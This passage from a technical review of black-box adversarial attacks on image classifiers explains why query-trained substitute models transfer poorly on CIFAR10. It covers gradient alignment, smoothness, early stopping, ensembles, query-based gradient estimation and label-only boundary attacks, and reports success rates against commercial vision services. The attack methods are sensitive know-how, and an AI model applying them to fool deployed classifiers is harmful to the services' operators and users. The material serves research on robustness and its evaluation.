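A stronger attack on the same kind of substitute did not help. Srisakaokul and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 30, and the CIFAR10 target still classified 70.7% of pictures correctly. In the multi-task study, which had a more accurate substitute, switching from FGSM to Carlini-Wagner with κ = 40 lowered the target's accuracy from 61.6% to 8.9%. The targets and perturbation sizes differed, but the results suggest that optimising against a substitute helps only if the substitute resembles the target closely enough.

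The 1% success rate that Hashemi and colleagues measured is weaker evidence about the substitute, because their target was unusually hard to fool. They also attacked it with an ensemble of four networks that they had trained on the full CIFAR10 training set, each with 90% to 94% accuracy. When the changes had an average L2 size of about 5.1, the ensemble succeeded on 25% of pictures and the substitute from 150 seeds succeeded on 14%. Even with larger changes, the ensemble never exceeded 39%. The ensemble's attack was targeted, which makes success harder, but much of the difficulty probably came from the target's adversarial training.

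### Why the substitutes learned so little

None of these teams varied one factor at a time, so the causes below are inferences from comparing their experiments.

The most likely cause is that the attackers had too few different pictures. If each of Ding and colleagues' five rounds doubled the set, their 1,500 seed pictures became 48,000, almost as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR10's training set. But those 48,000 showed only 1,500 different scenes, each in about 32 versions. When the team trained the same two architectures on the real training set, AlexNet reached 83.2% accuracy and VGG-16 reached 93.5%, but as substitutes both stayed below 46%.

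With 150 seeds, an attacker has about 15 pictures per class. Fifteen pictures can show many of the ways people write a 7, but they cannot cover the species, poses, colours and backgrounds in the bird pictures used to train the target.

Augmentation does not fill this gap, because it moves an existing picture along the substitute's gradient, which never turns a brown bird on a branch into a white bird in flight. On MNIST, augmentation greatly improved the MetaMind substitutes, probably because small changes to a few strokes resemble the differences between people's handwriting.

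The augmented pictures may also stop looking like photographs. At the usual step size λ of 0.1, a pixel value can change by 0.2 in two rounds and 0.5 in five. Hashemi and colleagues found that people had trouble classifying CIFAR10 pictures once FGSM had changed them by more than 32/255, or about 0.125. MNIST digits remain readable after much larger changes. The target's labels for distorted CIFAR10 pictures may reveal little about how it separates cats from dogs in real photographs, just as labels for random noise did not help the 2016 attack.

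The variety of the pictures probably matters more than their size. The traffic-sign pictures used in 2016, like CIFAR10 pictures, had about four times as many values as MNIST digits, yet substitutes for the traffic-sign classifier reached at least 60% accuracy from 1,000 seeds or fewer, though repeated photographs of the same signs may have helped. Traffic signs of one class share a fixed design and usually fill the picture, so, like digits, they vary less than CIFAR10's pictures of birds.

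Training on labels without probabilities may also have held the substitutes back. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the MNIST attackers also received only labels. The missing probabilities may matter more on CIFAR10, where cats and dogs look more alike than most pairs of digits and the attacker has few pictures to learn the difference from.

Hashemi and colleagues' attack gives this explanation some support. They trained substitutes with the same architecture on the target's logits, using eight noisy copies of each of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test pictures. Attacks using one substitute succeeded on 96% to 99% of pictures, and attacks using four succeeded on all of them, with an average L2 perturbation size of 2.79. But the substitutes also learned from far more pictures, including the ones under attack, and the attack was iterative and checked each step against the target. The experiment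 therefore cannot show how much the logits contributed.

LeNet's small size may have contributed to the failure, but a better architecture would probably not have saved the attack without more varied pictures. On MNIST, the target was itself LeNet, so a small substitute had no large network to imitate. On CIFAR10, the substitute had to imitate GoogLeNet, and a larger network might have done better. But the DeepFool team had trained a network also called LeNet to 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR10, and the small substitute in the multi-task study reached 78.6% with the full training set. The much larger VGG-16 reached only about 46% with 1,500 seeds.

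Later researchers have worked on both the data and the architecture. In *Delving into Data*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) studied which kinds of training data make a substitute's adversarial examples transfer better, a question they considered unexplored. In *DST*, Wang proposed adapting the substitute's structure to each target. The 2025 experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which generated pictures made the substitute far more effective, also suggests that the data was part of the problem.

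## What must a substitute get right for its adversarial examples to transfer?

Ding and colleagues' AlexNet substitute misclassified most CIFAR10 pictures, yet at a large budget its adversarial examples fooled the target 70% of the time. The attack relies on the substitute's input gradient, not its labels, and that gradient can be useful even at a picture the substitute misclassifies.

### A step helps only as far as the gradients agree

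Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much a step computed on one model raises the loss of another. Write g for the target's input gradient and h for the substitute's. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by about g·δ. An L2 attack on the substitute moves the picture a distance ε along h, so the target's loss rises by

g · (ε h / ‖h‖) = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

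where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along g itself and gain ε‖g‖. The substitute attack gains only a fraction cos θ of that, and this cosine is the gradient alignment. At an alignment of 0.5, the attacker needs about twice the white-box budget. At zero the step does nothing, and below zero it makes the target more confident in the correct class.

The formula also contains ‖g‖, the length of the target's gradient, which the attacker cannot change. Demontis and colleagues found that strong regularisation, which keeps a model simple during training, usually shortens this gradient and makes the model harder to attack.

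FGSM moves every pixel by ε, using only the signs of h. Each pixel where the two signs agree raises the target's loss by ε|gᵢ|, and each pixel where they differ lowers it by the same amount:

rise = ε · (sum of |gᵢ| where the signs agree − sum of |gᵢ| where they differ)

In the four-pixel classifier, A's lead over B starts at 1 and decreases in the direction (4, 2, 2, 1). The table shows what happens when a substitute gets some of that direction's signs wrong.

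| Signs from the substitute | A's lead on the target | ε must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +, +) | 1 − 9ε | 0.111 |
| (+, +, −, +) | 1 − 5ε | 0.2 |
| (+, −, −, +) | 1 − ε | 1.0 |

With two wrong signs the attack fails, because no pixel can move by more than 0.5.

An L2 step can succeed with the same two wrong signs if the substitute gets the sizes right. Suppose A's lead falls along (4, −2, −2, 1) in the substitute. The alignment is then (16 − 4 − 4 + 1)/25, or 0.36, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.2/0.36, or 0.556. Its largest change raises the first pixel by 0.444, which fits within the range. FGSM fails here because it changes the two pixels with wrong signs as much as the important first one.

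### Right labels, wrong gradients

The same example shows that a substitute can mislabel a picture and still have gradients that produce the right attack. Suppose a substitute copies the four-pixel classifier except that it adds 2 to B's logit. It gives the starting picture logits of 1, 2 and −1 and wrongly labels it B. But the weights are unchanged, and FGSM with the correct label A still raises all four pixels, as in the white-box attack.

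The attacker must use the target's label for the picture, though. If the attacker used the substitute's label, B, FGSM would lower all four pixels and increase A's lead on the target.

The substitute with two wrong signs has the opposite fault. It labels the starting picture correctly, but its FGSM examples don't transfer.

In a trained network, labels and gradients depend on the same weights, so they are unlikely to be this independent, but how closely they are related has to be measured experimentally.

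### How well the gradients of real networks agree

Papernot and colleagues tested whether the gradient signs of their MNIST substitutes agreed with the target's more often than they would by chance. They compared the signs pixel by pixel over a set of digits and computed a chi-square score, which is large when the signs are not independent. The substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for two random sets of signs.

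The score does not predict which substitute's adversarial examples transfer best. The substitute with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate, 75.74%, while the one with the highest score reached only 61.17%. Such a test on thousands of digits can detect even a weak link between two models.

Their maps of the agreement are more informative. The signs agreed most often in the centre of the picture, where the digits are, and agreement there increased with more rounds of substitute training. Substitutes with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels where the signs often agreed.

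On CIFAR10, even good substitutes have gradients that align poorly with the target's. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.141 between the gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. This is far from 1 but well above chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Yet PGD on the ResNet-18 fooled the VGG-16 on 71.4% of images at ε = 8/255.

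A rough calculation shows how so little agreement can be enough. Changing every value in a CIFAR10 image by 8/255, the usual budget, gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74. At an alignment of 0.141, this has about the same effect as a white-box step of 0.25. Rony and colleagues' white-box Carlini-Wagner attack needed a median of 0.145 on their CIFAR10 network. The comparison is approximate because the networks and attacks differ, but the usual budget seems large enough for a poorly aligned substitute to work.

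### Does accuracy predict the transfer rate?

Papernot and colleagues concluded from their traffic-sign attack that there was "no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability", because adversarial examples from the least accurate of their three substitutes transferred about as well as those from the other two. Three are too few to establish this, and another experiment in the same paper seems to contradict it.

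That experiment used nine substitute architectures against one MNIST target, all with the same seeds and six rounds of augmentation. Across the nine, the linear correlation between accuracy and transfer rate at ε = 0.4 is 0.88. It is still 0.81 without the one substitute that had the same architecture as the target.

Most of this correlation comes from one difference between the architectures, which is whether they have convolutional layers:

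| Substitutes | Number | Accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the target | 1 | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| Other convolutional networks | 5 | 74.7% to 79.2% | 61.2% to 66.0% |
| No convolutional layers | 3 | 69.0% to 71.3% | 43.5% to 54.5% |

The correlation is −0.26 within the group of five and about zero within the group of three. These groups are too small to rule out a real effect of accuracy. But the target was convolutional, and a similar architecture may improve both a substitute's accuracy and its gradient alignment without either causing the other.

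When Papernot and colleagues varied the augmentation step size λ within one architecture, the substitute's accuracy changed by no more than 3%, but raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 halved the transfer rate at ε = 0.25. Two substitutes with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well their adversarial examples transfer.

Accuracy early in training predicts transfer even less reliably. After two rounds, the substitute that eventually transferred best was the least accurate of the nine, at 30.5%.

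### DaST: substitutes with 20% to 25% accuracy

*DaST* reports the most striking case of inaccurate CIFAR10 substitutes that still transferred. The substitute learns from pictures that a second network, the generator, makes out of random noise. The generator's loss has two parts:

exp(−d) + 0.2 · (cross-entropy between the substitute's output and class n)

Here d measures how much the target and the substitute disagree about a generated image. The first part rewards the generator for images they disagree on, so that the substitute keeps getting new information.

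The second part of the loss prevents the generator from producing only a few classes. The generator has a separate branch for each class, and this part pushes branch n towards pictures of class n. Ideally the loss would use the target's classifications of these pictures, but that would require the target's gradients, so the method uses the substitute's classifications instead.

The CIFAR10 target was a VGG-16. One version of DaST used the target's probabilities and reached 25.15% accuracy on real test images, while another used only its labels and reached 20.35%. Random guessing would give 10%. The table compares their untargeted transfer rates with those of a ResNet-50 trained on the target's own training set.

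| Attack | ResNet-50 trained on real data | DaST with probabilities | DaST with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.10% | 39.63% | 22.65% |
| Iterative FGSM | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| PGD | 35.40% | 29.10% | 17.80% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9.76% | 13.52% | 10.34% |

The version with probabilities beat the ResNet-50 in six of the eight comparisons, which included four targeted tests. But in three of those six, its perturbations were 7% to 18% larger on average, and in a fourth, which used FGSM, it led by only half a point. Its two clearest wins were with the Carlini-Wagner attack, where it succeeded more often with slightly smaller perturbations.

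The label-only version, which matches the 2016 attacker, beat the ResNet-50 in one of eight comparisons, by 0.6 points. So the claim that a very inaccurate substitute can rival a properly trained one holds only for an attacker who sees probabilities. No test used random changes of the same size, so it is also hard to tell how much of the label-only version's 22.65% came from its gradients.

Within this one method, the more accurate version had the higher transfer rate in seven of the eight CIFAR10 comparisons and in all eight on MNIST. Against a model on Microsoft's Azure service, the label-only version was more accurate (90.75% against 79.35%) and also transferred better.

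Architecture again made a large difference. With a VGG-13 as the substitute, a close relative of the target, iterative FGSM fooled the target on 93.13% of pictures. Plain FGSM on the same VGG-13 fooled the target on only 6.87%, even though its perturbations were larger. The linear account cannot explain this gap, because it uses only the gradient at the original picture. The VGG-13's loss was probably so curved there that a single long step missed adversarial examples that several short steps could find.

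### Why simpler substitutes often transfer better

Demontis and colleagues tested whether a substitute's complexity, meaning how closely it can fit its training data, affects transfer separately from its accuracy. They used images of the MNIST digits 8 and 9, training the target and the substitute on separate sets of 5,900 and never querying the target. For each learning method, they trained one strongly and one weakly regularised model, choosing settings that gave similar accuracy. The strongly regularised models, which are simpler, usually made better substitutes, and so did models whose gradients aligned better with the target's.

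One explanation is that a complex model's loss has many local maxima, whose positions depend on which pictures were in the training set. An attack on the substitute moves toward the nearest maximum, and the target may not have one there. One can measure this dependence by training the substitute on different samples of data and computing the variance of its loss at the same picture.

A bump can spoil an attack even when the gradients agree perfectly at the start. Suppose that changing one pixel by u raises the target's loss by 2u and the substitute's by

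2u − 20u²

The substitute's loss and the target's loss both have a gradient of 2 at u = 0. With a budget of 0.1, an iterative attack on the substitute stops near u = 0.05, where the substitute's loss peaks. At that point the target's loss has risen by only 0.1. A white-box attack on the target would continue to u = 0.1 and raise its loss by 0.2.

### Smoothness and alignment together

Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness by how fast the input gradient changes as the image moves in the direction that changes the gradient most. They trained many ResNet-18 substitutes on CIFAR10, using different training methods to vary their smoothness and alignment. Two of the methods add a penalty to the training loss for large gradients with respect to the image, one using the gradient of the loss and the other the gradient of the logits. A third, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights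 whose loss stays low even after a small shift in the direction that raises the loss most.

| Training of the substitute | Alignment with VGG-16 | Transfer at 4/255 | Transfer at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Logit-gradient penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM with logit-gradient penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

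Penalizing loss gradients made the substitute much smoother but barely changed its alignment, and its transfer rate at 8/255 still rose by 22 points. At 4/255 the rate rose less, and the better-aligned substitutes transferred clearly better. This makes sense because a small perturbation stays close to the original image, where the first gradient still applies. A larger perturbation can move far enough away that a quickly changing gradient is no longer useful.

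The correlations follow the same pattern. For the VGG-16 target, the correlation between alignment and transfer fell from 0.92 at a perturbation budget of 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and transfer rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The correlation between accuracy and transfer was between −0.26 and 0.29 across four targets and three budgets.

Accuracy may still matter. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept all their regularised networks above 90% accuracy, and a difference between 91% and 95% may have no effect even if one between 45% and 90% has a large one. Their theoretical lower bound on transfer does fall as the substitute's error rises, but partly because they count a transfer only if the substitute classified the original picture correctly. Under that definition, a substitute with 25% accuracy could never have a transfer rate above 25%.

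Zhang and colleagues found that better generalisation can go with worse transfer. CutMix pastes patches of one training picture into another, which helps networks classify new pictures. Using it to train the substitute reduced the substitute's alignment with the VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.036. Transfer at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to 37.6% with the mildest setting and to 15.7% with the strongest. The researchers think that training on altered data pulls the substitute's gradients away from those of a target trained on ordinary pictures.

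Better alignment at the original picture doesn't guarantee better transfer either. Mixup, another such method, trains networks on blends of two pictures. When the target was a VGG-16 also trained with mixup, a mixup substitute had an alignment of 0.160 and a standard one 0.038, but the standard substitute fooled the target on 69.3% of pictures, compared with 54.4% for the mixup substitute. Mixup tended to make the CIFAR10 substitutes less smooth, which may be why the better alignment didn't help.

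### Slightly robust substitutes

Adversarial training with a small budget also improves a substitute, while a large budget can make it worse. Zhang and colleagues found that even a small budget made the network much smoother, while alignment declined slowly. Larger budgets added little further smoothness, but alignment kept falling.

They confirmed this on commercial image services with substitutes for ten ImageNet classes. At ε = 16/255, adversarial examples from a standard substitute fooled Alibaba's service on 52.2% of pictures. A slightly robust substitute raised the rate to 82.6%, but a more robust one reached only 60.0%.

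### Stopping the training early

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) proposed crafting adversarial examples on substitutes whose training was stopped early. It attributes these substitutes' success to a less curved loss with fewer local maxima where the attack can get stuck. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) studied when to stop training. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100, and tested it as a substitute against ten targets. For every target, transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first cut in learning rate.

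To check whether the learning-rate cut caused the peak, they trained five more networks, each with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak moved with the cut each time, although it was smaller when the cut came at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak.

The loss also became less sharp right after each cut, meaning it changed less when the weights shifted slightly. As training continued, sharpness increased again and transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues concluded that long training takes the weights into narrow regions where the features are too specific to that network.

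Other researchers had suggested that networks learn robust features first and brittle ones later. If so, adversarial examples from a substitute trained only on brittle features should keep transferring better as training continues. Gubri and colleagues trained networks on two altered versions of CIFAR10, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly brittle ones. Transfer peaked and then fell in both, which counts against that explanation.

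They also tried SAM with an unusually large shift in the weights, to avoid the narrow regions from the start. These are the average transfer rates on CIFAR10 at ε = 4/255:

| Training of the ResNet-50 substitute | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Standard, all 150 epochs | 56.06% |
| Slight adversarial training | 62.45% |
| Standard, stopped early | 70.16% |
| SAM with a large shift | 85.50% |

The fully trained network did worst, so the ResNet-50 in the *DaST* comparison may have been an easy rival to match.

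SAM with a large shift can lower a substitute's accuracy. On ImageNet, it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.84% to 67.89% but improved transfer. Zhang and colleagues found a larger trade-off among vision transformers. Adversarial examples from one trained with SAM, which had 73.7% accuracy, transferred better to all six targets they tested than those from a standard one with 84.5% accuracy. The two models also differed in their training data and in the size of the patches they divide images into, so SAM may not explain all of the improvement in transfer.

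Making a substitute simpler or smoother does not always improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues found that raising weight decay, a penalty on large weights, above the amount used for the target reduced transfer. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM usually beat the two gradient penalties on CIFAR10, although it left the network less smooth. On ten ImageNet classes, SAM usually did worse than the penalties.

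### When low accuracy is a warning

An early-stopped substitute is undertrained in a different sense from the failed CIFAR10 substitutes. Gubri and colleagues stopped training their network after it had seen the full training set about 50 times. Ding and colleagues also trained their substitutes for 50 epochs per round, but on altered copies of only 1,500 pictures, and stopping earlier could not have made up for such a small set of pictures.

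Low accuracy is therefore a bad sign when it comes from too little or too uniform data. Such a substitute's gradients probably reflect the few pictures it was trained on, and different seeds might have produced quite different gradients. On the linear account, the substitute should fail first at small budgets, since poor alignment increases the ε an attacker needs. Ding and colleagues' AlexNet substitute fits this pattern, because its adversarial examples rarely fooled the target at ε = 0.03 but usually did at 0.1.

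SAM, early stopping and slight adversarial training can improve transfer while lowering a substitute's accuracy, so a loss of a few points from these methods is weak evidence of worse transfer. Accuracy is most useful for comparing substitutes that share an architecture and a training method, but the experiment with λ shows that even then it can fail to reflect a large difference in transfer.

An attacker cannot measure gradient alignment without the target's gradients, but can measure transfer directly. Sending the target 100 adversarial examples gives the transfer rate to within about ten percentage points. Sending another 100 pictures with random changes of the same size would show how many errors come from the size of the change alone. Together these take 200 queries, compared with 6,400 to train a substitute from 100 seeds in six rounds. Wang and colleagues could have used the same test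 to check whether their CIFAR10 substitute was really too poor to use.

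## How are black-box attacks made when a query-trained substitute is too weak?

If a substitute's adversarial examples rarely fool the target, the attacker can train it on more real pictures, use a public model instead, or query the target about each picture under attack. These methods differ mainly in what the attacker needs:

| Method | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
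| Original substitute attack | About 100 seed pictures, labels | Thousands, once |
| Substitute trained on real data | A large share of the training set | None, or one per training picture |
| Public pretrained models | Models for a similar task | None |
| Search using probabilities | Probabilities | Up to thousands per picture |
| Walk along the boundary | Labels | Often over 10,000 per picture |
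| Pretrained models plus search | Public models, probabilities | About 100 per picture |

### Training the substitute on real data

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) measured how much real training data helps a black-box attacker on CIFAR10 in *Beware the Black-Box*. The target was an undefended ResNet56 with 92.8% accuracy, and the substitute was a small network with four convolutional layers. The attacker received between 1% and 100% of the 50,000 training images, labelled them by querying the target, and trained the substitute in four rounds with Jacobian-based augmentation. In a further test, the attacker had every image with its original label but could not query the target.

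The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The journal version by Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) gives the L∞ budget as 0.05, about 1.6 times the usual 8/255. The last two columns use iterative FGSM with momentum, which adds up gradients from successive steps.

| Real pictures | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | With momentum | With momentum, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.9% | 23.4% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
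| 12,500 | 44.9% | 36.2% | 40.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 | 57.7% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 17.4% |
| 37,500 | 57.5% | 52.2% | 60.8% | 17.8% |
| 50,000 | 66.6% | 61.3% | 74.1% | 22.3% |
| 50,000, no queries | 55.7% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 14.7% |

The attacker with 500 pictures is similar to the attacker in the original substitute attack. With the full training set, the same small substitute fooled the target about three times as often, so the substitute's size was not the main obstacle.

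Real data can also replace queries. In attacks with momentum, an attacker with all the images but no query access did better than one with half the images and query access. As published, the algorithm trains on eight times the starting set in its last round, so the second attacker needed about 200,000 queries.

According to Mahmood and colleagues, querying helps because the target's labels make the substitute adapt to the target. But the querying attacker also trained on augmented images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the augmentation.

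The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 1.4% of images with the full training set and queries. It probably stopped just past the substitute's decision boundary, as it does when κ is zero.

### Public models and ensembles

An attacker often doesn't need to train a substitute, because researchers publish networks trained on ImageNet and other large collections. The attacker can download several and attack them together, for example by averaging their logits. A change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one network.

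Suppose three substitutes for the four-pixel classifier each get a different sign wrong. A's lead over B falls along (4, −2, 2, 1) in the first, (4, 2, −2, 1) in the second and (4, 2, 2, −1) in the third. FGSM needs an ε above 0.2 if it uses only the first or second substitute, and above 0.143 if it uses only the third. The average of the three is (4, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33), which has every sign right, so FGSM on the average needs an ε above only 0.111, as in the white-box case. Averaging wouldn't correct a sign that all three substitutes got wrong.

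In model tuning, the attacker trains a single public network a little further and samples several sets of weights to form an ensemble. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 30 transfer attacks and found this approach the most promising, although the extra training takes more computation.

### Why momentum and input transformations help

An iterative attack can fit its perturbation too closely to the substitute. Momentum reduces this by following a running sum of gradients, where g is the newest gradient and μ is often 1:

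m ← μm + g / ‖g‖₁
x ← clip(x + α · sign(m))

In the earlier one-pixel example, the target's loss rises by 2u and the substitute's by 2u − 20u². With steps of 0.02, plain iterative FGSM on the substitute ends up alternating between 0.04 and 0.06. With momentum, the first three gradients point upwards and together outweigh the next two, which point downwards, so the pixel reaches the budget of 0.10 after five steps. The target's loss then rises by 0.2 instead of about 0.1.

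The number of steps matters, because in this example the pixel is back at 0.02 after ten. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar decline on ImageNet, where momentum attacks did best with ten steps and got worse with more. Smaller steps, or resetting the momentum to zero every few steps, largely fixed this.

Momentum also helps only when the substitute is reasonably good. In the CIFAR10 experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, it improved iterative FGSM by 12.8 points when the attacker had all the training images, but weakened it by 2.7 points when the attacker had only 500.

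Input transformations change the picture before each gradient computation, for example by randomly resizing and padding it. The attack therefore builds up perturbations that work on many versions of the picture, rather than ones that depend on an exact alignment of pixels. Training on varied pictures helps networks generalise for much the same reason.

The best untargeted attack in *BlackboxBench*, structure invariant attack (SIA), applies several transformations within a single picture. Of the 98 pairs of methods tested, SIA combined with an ensemble that averages logits had the highest average success rate, 78.5% on ImageNet. SIA worked less well with model tuning, perhaps because networks with sampled weights handle heavily altered pictures worse than fully trained networks do.

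### Targeted transfer

Targeted attacks transfer much less often than untargeted ones, as the CIFAR10 table shows. They work only if the chosen class lies in roughly the same direction from the input in both the substitute and the target model.

Some attacks transfer poorly from a substitute because they are stopped too soon. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, ran targeted transfer attacks on the ImageNet network DenseNet201 for longer than usual. The success rate of one attack, which combines momentum with random resizing, rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. The attacks fooled the substitutes almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped at that point would have missed most of the successful transfers.

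Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks after equal running time rather than an equal number of steps, because a fast attack may look weaker than a slow one after 40 steps but do better after half an hour. They also found that the attacker has no reliable signal for when to stop. On one adversarially trained target, transfer peaked at about ten steps even though the loss on the substitutes kept rising.

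### Transfer between different kinds of network

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let distant patches influence each other directly, while convolutional networks start by combining information within small neighbourhoods. An earlier study had found that attacks transferred surprisingly poorly between the two types, so Zheng and colleagues tested every pairing of 12 ImageNet networks, six convolutional (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and six transformers (ViT and Swin).

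Adversarial examples transferred well within each family, but network type did not reliably predict transfer between families. Examples also transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, so an attacker who has only convolutional models can still attack some transformers.

How similar the attacks' perturbations were on the two networks predicted transfer better. Adversarial divergence, a score that measures this similarity, was lower for pairs with more transfer. But an attacker would have to query a hidden target before computing the score for it.

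### Transfer to robustly trained networks

Robustly trained targets are harder to fool, and attacks differ more in how often they succeed against them. Suya and colleagues found that almost all untargeted attacks had success rates near 100% on ordinary ImageNet targets at a perturbation budget of 16/255. On an adversarially trained Inception v3, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. Reducing the budget to 8/255 also made attacks much less effective on an ordinary network, where some succeeded less than 60% of the time.

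Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between networks trained in the same way, so an attacker who expects a robust target should probably include robust models in the ensemble. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers to study how adversarial training affects how well a network works as a substitute. They argue that tests of a robust model should also measure how well adversarial examples made on it transfer to other models, since anyone can attack a published model and use the resulting examples against another.

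Researchers are still revising how they compare transfer attacks. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) proposes categories and evaluation guidelines, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) provides a review and benchmark.

### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker doesn't need a substitute. In the four-pixel classifier, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's is exactly A's lead, Z_A − Z_B. The attacker queries the original picture and finds a lead of 1, then raises each pixel in turn by 0.01 and finds leads of 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. From these five queries the attacker gets the direction (4, 2, 2, 1), and an FGSM step of 0.12 changes the label.

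*ZOO* introduced this approach for neural networks, but measuring every value separately takes too many queries on larger images. At two queries per value, estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR10 image and more than half a million for a 299 × 299 ImageNet image.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) measures the slope in random directions instead. For a random direction v, the attacker queries x + hv and x − hv and computes

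slope = (loss(x + hv) − loss(x − hv)) / 2h

The attacker then multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results. Directions that raise the loss get positive weight and those that lower it get negative weight, so the average tends towards the true gradient.

A rough calculation suggests that few directions may be enough. With k random directions in an image of n values, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is typically about √(k/n). On CIFAR10, 61 directions require 122 queries per step and give a cosine of 0.141, the same alignment that Zhang and colleagues measured between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. The estimate's errors are also random, so they partly cancel over many steps, whereas a substitute's errors tend to recur.

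Other attacks use the probabilities without estimating a gradient. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, changes randomly placed squares of the picture and keeps a change if the loss improves. In *BlackboxBench*, it fooled the target on 31% of pictures at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and on all of them at 32/255, where NES reached 79%.

### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

Labels reveal the most close to the boundary, where even a tiny change can alter them. Attacks that use only labels therefore start from a picture that the target already misclassifies and work back towards the original:

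1. Choose a starting picture with a wrong label, or with the desired label for a targeted attack.
2. Bisect the line between it and the original to find the boundary.
3. Query many small random changes around that point. Add up those that give the wrong label and subtract the others, which estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
4. Take a step in that direction, bisect towards the original again, and repeat.

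For the four-pixel classifier, the attacker could start from an all-white picture, which the classifier labels B. With about ten queries, the attacker finds a point on the boundary where every pixel has a brightness of 0.611, at an L2 distance of 0.222 from the original. The attacker then uses the random changes to find the direction (4, 2, 2, 1), and repeating the process moves the picture along the boundary towards the point nearest the original, at a distance of 0.2. DeepFool finds that point in one step because it can compute the gradients.

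A simpler version takes random steps and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original without restoring the correct label.

In Suya and colleagues' targeted setting, the best attack using only the predicted label succeeded on about 20% of images within 10,000 queries, while attacks using all the class probabilities almost always succeeded.

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top class and its probability. Surprisingly, an attack that used only the label mostly did better. Knowing the probability cannot make the attacker's task harder, so better attacks for this setting should be possible. Many real services return only the top few scores, yet the survey found just one earlier attack designed for them.

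### Combining public models with queries

The strongest query attacks in *BlackboxBench* also use public models, whether the target returns probabilities or only labels. These attacks get promising directions from the public models and use the target's answers to correct those directions.

Even a simple combination saves many queries. Suya and colleagues first attacked four public models and ran Square Attack only on the pictures that failed to transfer. They used the test setup of an earlier attack, ODS-RGF, which takes its search directions from public models:

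| Attack | Success | Average queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The number of queries per picture probably varies widely around the average of 117. If the pictures that failed to transfer took the usual 2,317 queries each and the rest took one, the failures would make up only about 5% of the total.

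### When the original method is a fair test

The original substitute attack is a fair test of what an attacker can do with few pictures, only labels from the target and no public model for a similar task. It also suits an attacker who wants to fool the target on many pictures, because the queries for training the substitute are made only once. Square Attack averages 2,317 queries per picture, so it exceeds the MetaMind attack's total of 6,400 on the third picture.

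On CIFAR10, the original method understates what most attackers could do. The training pictures are public, so the failure of Wang and colleagues' substitute is weak evidence that an attacker who downloads them would also fail. The method also understates what attackers could do when the target returns probabilities or allows thousands of queries about one picture. Mahmood and colleagues left query attacks out of their study because some defences add random noise that can disrupt the queries.

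Benchmarks with public models can have the opposite problem, because the substitute and the target are usually trained on the same data, which someone attacking a company's private model may not have. Suya and colleagues consider it more realistic that the attacker has many images that only partly resemble the target's training data, but they found almost no research on how well attacks work in that case.

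## When does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

When an attack fails, either the model has no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation or the attack missed one that exists. Defensive distillation is a well-known example of the second case. Carlini and Wagner showed that distilled models still had adversarial examples, even though the defense had seemed to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

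### How defensive distillation works

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to copy a large one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a temperature T:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / (exp(Z₁/T) + … + exp(Zₘ/T))

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 1, 0 and −1 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100.

1. Train the first network at temperature T.
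2. Record its probabilities for every training picture, still at temperature T.
3. Train the second network to reproduce those probabilities at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

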